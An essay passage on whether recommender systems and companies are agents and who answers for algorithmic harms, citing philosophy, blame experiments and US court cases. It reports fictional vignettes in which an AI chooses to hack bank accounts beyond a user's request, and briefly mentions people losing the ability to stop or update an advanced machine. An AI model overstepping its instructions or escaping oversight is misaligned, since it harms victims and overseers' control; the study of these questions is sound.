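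Whether participants lack control can depend on whether they organise. Suppose that listeners have played a six-minute song 200,000 times and finished it 60 per cent of the time, while they finish a shorter rival 70 per cent of the time. Leah alone can hardly affect either figure. But if a thousand fans each play the long song to the end a hundred times, it will have 220,000 finished plays out of 300,000, or 73 per cent, and will overtake its rival. Cristianini and Scantamburlo note that systems which rely on people's ratings need defences against participants who use such tricks. The autonomy of such a machine is therefore a matter of degree, and depends partly on those defences.

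### Companies as group agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organisations can be agents. They define an agent as something that has states that represent its surroundings, states that motivate it, such as goals, and the capacity to process both and act on them. The company that runs Leah's music service could meet these conditions. Its reports represent how many subscribers are leaving, its budget and targets express its goals, and its staff carry out its decisions.

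List and Pettit use a voting puzzle to answer sceptics who might say that "the company decided" is just shorthand for what most of its managers decided. Suppose three managers agree that the playlist should switch its target from finished songs to minutes played if and only if listeners are tired of short songs *and* the new system can be ready by spring.

| | Are listeners tired of short songs? | Can the system be ready by spring? | Should the playlist switch? |
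|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Carla** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict the rule that all three accept, so the company needs another procedure to act coherently. It could vote only on the two reasons and apply the rule to the results. It would then switch, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. Someone who had asked each manager only about the switch would have predicted that the company wouldn't make it.

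This shows that a group's judgement on a question needn't match what most of its members think about it. It doesn't show that there is anything in the company besides people, records and procedures, and List and Pettit don't claim that there is. A sceptic who knew the voting procedure and every manager's view on all three questions could predict the switch without mentioning a group agent. List and Pettit's view is stronger when the membership changes, since a company can keep pursuing the same goal after all the original managers have left.

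List compares companies with AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). People create both, and both can be non-human, goal-directed agents that affect the social world. If a company can be an agent because of how it is organised, software can't be disqualified merely because it lacks a human mind.

The ranking model still has to meet the conditions. Its predictions plausibly represent something about Leah, but the preference for high scores is in the company's code. List's comparison therefore supports the agency of the model and the code together better than that of the model alone.

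Borch's *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* treats the relation between a firm and its software as delegation. Economists use "agent" for someone who makes decisions for another party, the principal, and study what goes wrong when the two have different goals or information. Leah's service has a problem of this sort. The company wants her to renew her subscription, but the playlist promotes songs she is likely to finish, which may bore her by the end of the year. The model doesn't have to want anything for this mismatch to arise, just as a badly chosen bonus scheme can work against a company's interests without wanting anything.

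Machine learning systems also influence the companies that use them. In a case study of a Danish start-up that uses machine learning for sustainable pension investments, Dahlman, Gulbrandsen and Just describe how the organisation and its main algorithm shape each other. The music company might likewise create a team to raise its finished-song figures, and some of its staff would then have a stake in keeping the target.

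### Replacing the parts

One way to choose between these candidates is to replace parts of the arrangement and see whether the tendency continues. The table gives invented results for the weekly playlist.

| What changes | Songs under three minutes, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Engineers retrain the model on new data with the same target | 17 |
| New managers and engineers take over and keep the target | 18 |
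| The service moves to a country where people finish nearly every song, and engineers retrain the model there | 10 |
| The company changes the target to minutes played | 7 |

In this example, the tendency to favour short songs remains after the model's old parameters and everyone who worked on it are gone. It mostly disappears if either the listeners or the target changes. It therefore belongs to the combination of this target with listeners like these, which is close to Cristianini and Scantamburlo's unit. A tendency to place one obscure singer too high might disappear at the next retraining, so it would belong to that version of the model. The pursuit of subscription income would continue in all five rows of the table, and it belongs to the company.

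Something can persist while its parts are replaced without being an agent. A traffic jam, for example, can stay at the same bend in a road for an hour while every car in it leaves and others join.

### Blocking the way

Something that pursues a goal should try another method when its usual one is blocked. Cristianini and Scantamburlo compare autonomous social machines with control systems, which measure the current state, compare it with a target and act to reduce the difference. Whether the model, the company or the whole network does this for the playlist depends on the obstacle.

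Suppose a record label withdraws a short song that would have been first on Leah's list. The software moves the next song up without retraining or human help. If listeners instead become more patient and start finishing long songs, the ranking will be out of date until automatic retraining on new listening data corrects it. The platform and its users make this correction together, and nobody at the company needs to notice the change.

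Suppose a faulty update makes the app log every song as skipped. Retraining makes the problem worse, because the model learns to predict that nobody will finish any song. Listeners can't fix it either. Engineers have to notice that the data is wrong, fix the app and discard the bad data. A new law against recording skips would require even more of the company, which would have to find another measure or another product.

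The company can therefore correct for the widest range of obstacles, and it can also change the target. The wider network has no comparable ability. If the service went bankrupt, Leah would move to a competitor and musicians would look for other ways to reach listeners, but these reactions wouldn't restore the playlist or serve any shared target. If one thing has to count as the agent behind the weekly playlist, the company is the best candidate.

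### Predicting the playlist

A third way to choose is to pick the description that predicts best, which depends on what is being predicted. The model's scores would help predict next Monday's songs, but the company's finances would be more useful for predicting whether the playlist will exist in two years.

To predict the playlist's effect on music, we have to study the platform, its users and the musicians together. Short songs make up 30 per cent of the catalogue and 60 per cent of Leah's playlist, so the ranking multiplies the odds of a short song by 3.5, from 30:70 to 60:40. Suppose musicians respond by releasing more short songs, until these make up 40 per cent of the catalogue. If the ranking still multiplies the odds by 3.5, they become 70:30 in the playlist, and Leah gets 21 short songs instead of 18. Someone who studied only the ranking and the listeners would miss this change, because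 the ranking's lean is as strong as before and the listeners are no less patient.

Tsvetkova and colleagues make the same point about systems of interacting people and machines, whose collective outcomes can't be deduced from the behaviour of either alone. They set recommenders aside as background infrastructure because they are interested in machines that behave as social actors. But the feedback between playlist and musicians has the same property. However, a system's outcomes can be unpredictable from its parts without the system being an agent, as the flash crash showed.

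### Where the answers conflict

Several of these descriptions can be true together. Ada can cast a vote while the company makes a decision. The company can also set the target while the model ranks the songs, the listeners supply the data and the skip button makes it easy to act on impatience. Researchers often differ only in what they set out to explain. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* lists the main units that different disciplines study. For example, psychologists study individuals, management scholars study organisations, and science and technology scholars study whole sociotechnical systems.

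The platform and the company conflict as candidates for the agent. Cristianini and Scantamburlo's machine is autonomous only if no participant can determine how it behaves, and they write that none of the human participants shares its goal of more clicks or sales. Leah fits this description, but the managers want more clicks and sales and can change the target in an afternoon. If the managers count as participants, the playlist isn't an autonomous social machine, and if they don't, it is autonomous only until they intervene. A defender of the view could reply that the managers often have less control than they seem to, because they can change the target without knowing what else will change with it. Savolainen argues that nobody controls, or necessarily even knows, all the rules of an algorithmic system that keeps developing as people use it.

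The two accounts also disagree about purposes. Cristianini and Scantamburlo adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does". University rankings, for example, began as a way to make universities accountable, but universities reorganised themselves to climb them, and on this view that effect became part of the rankings' purpose. By the same reasoning, making songs shorter is now a purpose of the playlist. For List and Pettit, the company has this goal only if it has a state that motivates it to shorten songs, so a side effect isn't enough. Even if the managers learned of the effect, discussed it and kept the target, they might only be tolerating it. If they would be content for songs to stop getting shorter while subscriptions kept rising, then shortening songs was never the company's goal.

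## Whether calling a system an agent shifts responsibility away from people

Suppose Marta's feed puts a fraudulent investment scheme at the top of her screen, and she loses £2,000 to it. When she complains, the company says that the algorithm chose the post and nobody there did. Critics of machine agency worry about this reply because, if sociologists and philosophers agree that a recommender acts, they seem to give its makers an excuse.

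A company that blames its recommender for promoting a post assumes that it didn't promote the post if the recommender did, and that a company is responsible only for what it does itself. Both assumptions are doubtful. But a bad excuse can still persuade the public or a judge, so how people respond to it also matters.

### Mystery, control and the responsibility gap

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) criticises the way people present deep learning as magical and beyond scientific explanation, yet able to read a person's identity or character with great accuracy. One example is a 2018 study of a model that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs. The model was right for 81 per cent of men and 71 per cent of women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges, but the researchers could only speculate about why. Campolo and Crawford argue that this mixture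 of accuracy and mystery puts such systems beyond liability, because their makers can ask "how could we have known?" *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) takes up the same critique in a law journal.

Marta received a slightly different excuse. "How could we have known?" is a plea of ignorance, which a company can also make about a chemical that nobody regards as an agent. Someone can also call X's recommender an agent while examining its published weights one by one. The best response is to explain how the system works, whatever one calls it.

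Airoldi's warning that the cultural view can slide into anthropomorphism is closer to Marta's case. Airoldi argues that if developers and managers can claim to have no control over their artificial agents, it becomes harder to establish "chains of power" that lead back to them. In Marta's case, the chain leads from the post to the predicted reactions, then to the weights, and then to whoever set the weights. Someone who accepts "the algorithm chose it" as an explanation will stop looking before reaching that person.

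A more serious version of the worry concerns people's control over a system, however they talk about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Matthias's argument that a "responsibility gap" is growing because the less people can control a complex technology directly, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for what it does. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm 2017) summarises Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap. Sparrow argues that the programmers can't fully predict what the weapon will do, the officers' orders don't fully determine it, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. He concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

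### Acting and answering for it

One party often acts while another answers for it, as an owner does when a dog bites someone. Parents apologise, and may pay, when their toddler pours juice into a neighbour's piano. If a delivery driver hits a parked car during his rounds, his employer will usually have to pay for the damage, even though the driver is an adult who can also answer for himself. Holding the owner, the parents or the employer responsible doesn't require denying that the dog, the toddler or the driver did something.

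Nyholm uses such cases to argue that machines can be agents without creating a responsibility gap. He distinguishes increasingly demanding kinds of agency. A self-driving car has a basic kind because it uses information about its surroundings to pursue a destination. It does this within traffic rules and under the supervision of people who can stop or update it. It lacks responsible agency, which would require it to understand criticism of its conduct and to defend or change that conduct in response. A small child may also lack responsible agency, although she can do many more kinds of things than the car.

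Nyholm also asks who started the activity. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and supervises her, the two are collaborating, even if the child does all the raking. He then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult is supervising.

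Nyholm suggests finding the people responsible for a machine by asking who supervises it, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe what it does, and who understands roughly how it works. For X's feed, the answer to most of these questions is the company. Marta's likes influence the order of posts, and she can switch to the newest-first feed, but she can't see the predictions or change the weights.

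The answers are less clear for cars. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla expressed sympathy but said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Tesla avoided responsibility by pointing to the driver rather than the car, so refusing to call machines agents would not prevent this.

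One might object that a car can't collaborate with anybody, because collaboration requires partners who understand that they share a task. If so, the car's owner is using a tool and its makers are supplying one, and they can be responsible for it as people are for a chainsaw. This objection affects Nyholm's description of the car much more than his conclusion about people's responsibility.

Sparrow's point about prediction is also weaker than it seems. Nyholm notes that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the harm it does, because they chose to use something unpredictable. Nyholm accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of an advanced machine and could neither stop nor update it. Even then, a company that released the machine knowing this might happen would be responsible for releasing it.

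### Johnson's landmine

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, defends human responsibility without granting that machines are moral agents. She adopts a traditional account of action much like Davidson's, with the further condition that the action affects somebody who can be harmed or helped. On her account, computers meet every condition except the one about mental states, which must include an "intending to act". She illustrates this with two men who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, but only one of them shoots her. Johnson attributes the difference to the shooter's intending to act, which she says comes from his freedom.

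Johnson also denies that computers are morally neutral. Suppose a landmine kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody intended to kill the child, and the mine exploded without anyone operating it. But its designers built it to explode under pressure, and soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson concludes that the designer, user and artefact acted together.

Johnson reaches the same conclusion about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better ways to do so. Its designer and user may eventually not know how it gets into the computers. Johnson argues that they took a risk with consequences they couldn't foresee, and that they are still part of the action.

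The weakest part of her argument is the claim that computers can *never* be moral agents. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious and that we can't know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it. This gives us reason to doubt that computers could be free, but it doesn't show that they couldn't be. Her account of responsibility doesn't need the stronger claim, because even if the infecting program were an agent in some sense, one person would still have designed it and another launched it.

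Applying Johnson's trio of designer, artefact and user to a feed requires care. Marta is a "user" of X, but she isn't in the position of the soldier who places the mine, because the company both designs and deploys the recommender. Treating her as the deployer would give her part of the blame for a fraud that X's own software showed her.

### Sripada on reinforcement learning

Sripada (2026) argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that a reinforcement learning system can't be truly responsible for what it does, however sophisticated it becomes. By "responsible" he means that it would be appropriate to praise, blame or punish the system for what it does.

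Suppose a system gets 10 points of reward for cheese and none for grapes. It might get grapes by accident, or because it hasn't learned which action leads to which food. But if it has learned this and makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because training counts a change as an improvement only if it increases reward. A designer has to set the reward in advance. Sripada concludes that a system with a bad reward function isn't to blame for acting badly.

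The total-clicks ranker is in the same position: if its estimates are right and it makes no errors, it will show Marta outrage.

Sripada considers several ways the system might still be made responsible. Engineers could make it choose at random occasionally, but this would only make it less predictable. They could let it choose among several reward functions, but it would need another reward function to guide that choice, which would also be fixed in advance.

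A more interesting reply is that a system might outgrow a bad reward, just as someone with mistaken beliefs can correct them if she sees enough evidence. Sripada answers that a mistaken belief corresponds to a mistaken estimate of what an action is worth, which reinforcement learning does correct. The reward function corresponds instead to the standard of accuracy by which evidence counts for or against a belief, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

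The argument that a system isn't responsible because its reward is fixed rests on an intuition that not everyone will share. We often blame a cruel man because he knowingly acts on cruel values, without first asking whether he could have learned to value something else.

If the argument succeeds, a company can't pass moral blame to its recommender, but it doesn't follow that the company deserves the blame. Sripada adds that people may also be reinforcement learners, with rewards set by biology, though he regards this as an open empirical question. If they are, the managers who chose clicks as the reward aren't truly responsible either. There would still be a practical reason to make the company pay. Unlike the recommender, the company's managers can understand a complaint about the reward and replace that reward, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to do so.

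### Whom people blame

Several organisations and researchers have warned that humanlike descriptions of AI protect companies. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends more operational language in policy. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) for the American campaign group EPIC, asks people to describe generative AI systems as "products—not people". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that talk of a self-driving car's poor judgement after a crash may distract from its developers and operators, but that researchers still need controlled, long-term studies of how much such framing matters.

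Some earlier experiments support the warning. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) cites a finding by Epstein and colleagues that people considered an AI more responsible for creating a painting when the AI was described as a humanlike agent rather than a tool. Petersen, in *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing*, cites Bigman and colleagues (2023) for the claim that seeing an AI as an agent can make people hold the company less responsible for what the AI does.

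In an experiment by Mello and colleagues, 430 people read six descriptions of good and bad things done by an AI home assistant that was very, slightly or not at all humanlike. People blamed the assistant more when it was more humanlike. Those who held the AI more responsible tended to hold the company less responsible, with a strong correlation of −0.68. But this correlation compares participants with one another, and some people may be inclined to hold machines rather than companies responsible, however humanlike the machine is. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that describing the assistant as humanlike made people hold the company less responsible.

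*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording more directly, with 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommenders, in humanlike or neutral language. The humanlike version described recommenders as "strongly influencing" what people buy, and the neutral one said companies use them to do this. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

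The wording did not substantially change participants' views on responsibility or anything else the survey measured. A separate group who read articles about the dangers of AI did change their views, so it was possible to change people's minds in one sitting. Hou and colleagues conclude that any immediate effect of the wording is small, but that repeated exposure might have a larger one.

Their measure of responsibility could also miss some effects. If humanlike wording lowered someone's blame for the developer from 90 to 70 on a scale of 100 and raised her blame for the AI from 20 to 40, she would still rank the developer above the AI. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large change in whom people hold *most* responsible, but weaker evidence about smaller changes in how much they blame each party.

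The two experiments may also have produced different results because the researchers described different things. Mello and colleagues changed the description of the assistant whose actions people judged, whereas Hou and colleagues changed background reading about a whole technology. If so, a company would gain little from calling recommenders agents in general, and more from describing a particular incident as the recommender's own decision.

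In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what an AI did rather than how they described it. In their stories, an AI hacks into bank accounts after an exchange with a user. About 160 people rated how much blame the AI and the user each deserved, from 0 to 100.

| What happens in the story | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
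|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the user less when the AI chose the method, which seems reasonable, because a user who asks an AI for money hasn't told it to commit a crime. Whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no further difference.

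When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, people judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same choice. A person who decided to hack after an AI told her to make money got a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the original story. This fits earlier work. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) varied only whether the decision-maker in one scenario was a human, an AI or a corporation, and Carro and Lagnado report that the AI got the least blame.

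The most relevant of their experiments adds a developer who had either ignored security test results or failed to run the tests. Participants rated the developer as an important cause of the harm in both versions. They blamed the user less, while their judgements of the AI hardly changed. In these stories, recognising the AI as a major cause did not clear the developer of responsibility. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame both the AI and the developer heavily.

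Another result gives more support to the worry. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the user less, with an average rating of 28 compared with 50 when there was a single AI. Describing more parts of the machine may therefore reduce blame for people, at least for users. However, the two groups were recruited for different experiments, and all these ratings are opinions about brief fictional stories.

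### Recommendations in American courts

Courts have mostly decided whose act a recommendation is without asking whether the recommender system is an agent. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a platform is expressing itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The majority left open how to treat a feed that responds only to what users do online.

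In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett described a platform whose owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. She asked whether a human being with free-speech rights would then have made an expressive choice, and she didn't propose that the tool might have such rights itself. If no human has made that choice, a company that says "the algorithm decided" could weaken its own claim to constitutional protection.

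*Anderson v. TikTok* concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to her. Her mother sued the company for negligence and for supplying a defective product. The trial court dismissed the case under Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. In 2024, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived much of the case. Following *Moody*, it treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. One judge wrote separately, with more emphasis on TikTok's conduct in distributing the videos. The court didn't decide whether the feed was a defective product.

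The reasoning in *Anderson* is open to dispute. A newspaper also expresses something when it chooses which readers' letters to print, and such choices are a large part of publishing. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, treated Facebook's algorithmic sorting as part of publishing other people's content and held that Section 230 protected the company. The decision rested on that legal protection for publishers, not on the idea that the algorithm had acted in Meta's place.

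People who believe that a machine caused harm can still bring claims against its maker. Carro and Lagnado mention two American families who blame chatbots for the deaths of their teenage children and have sued the companies.
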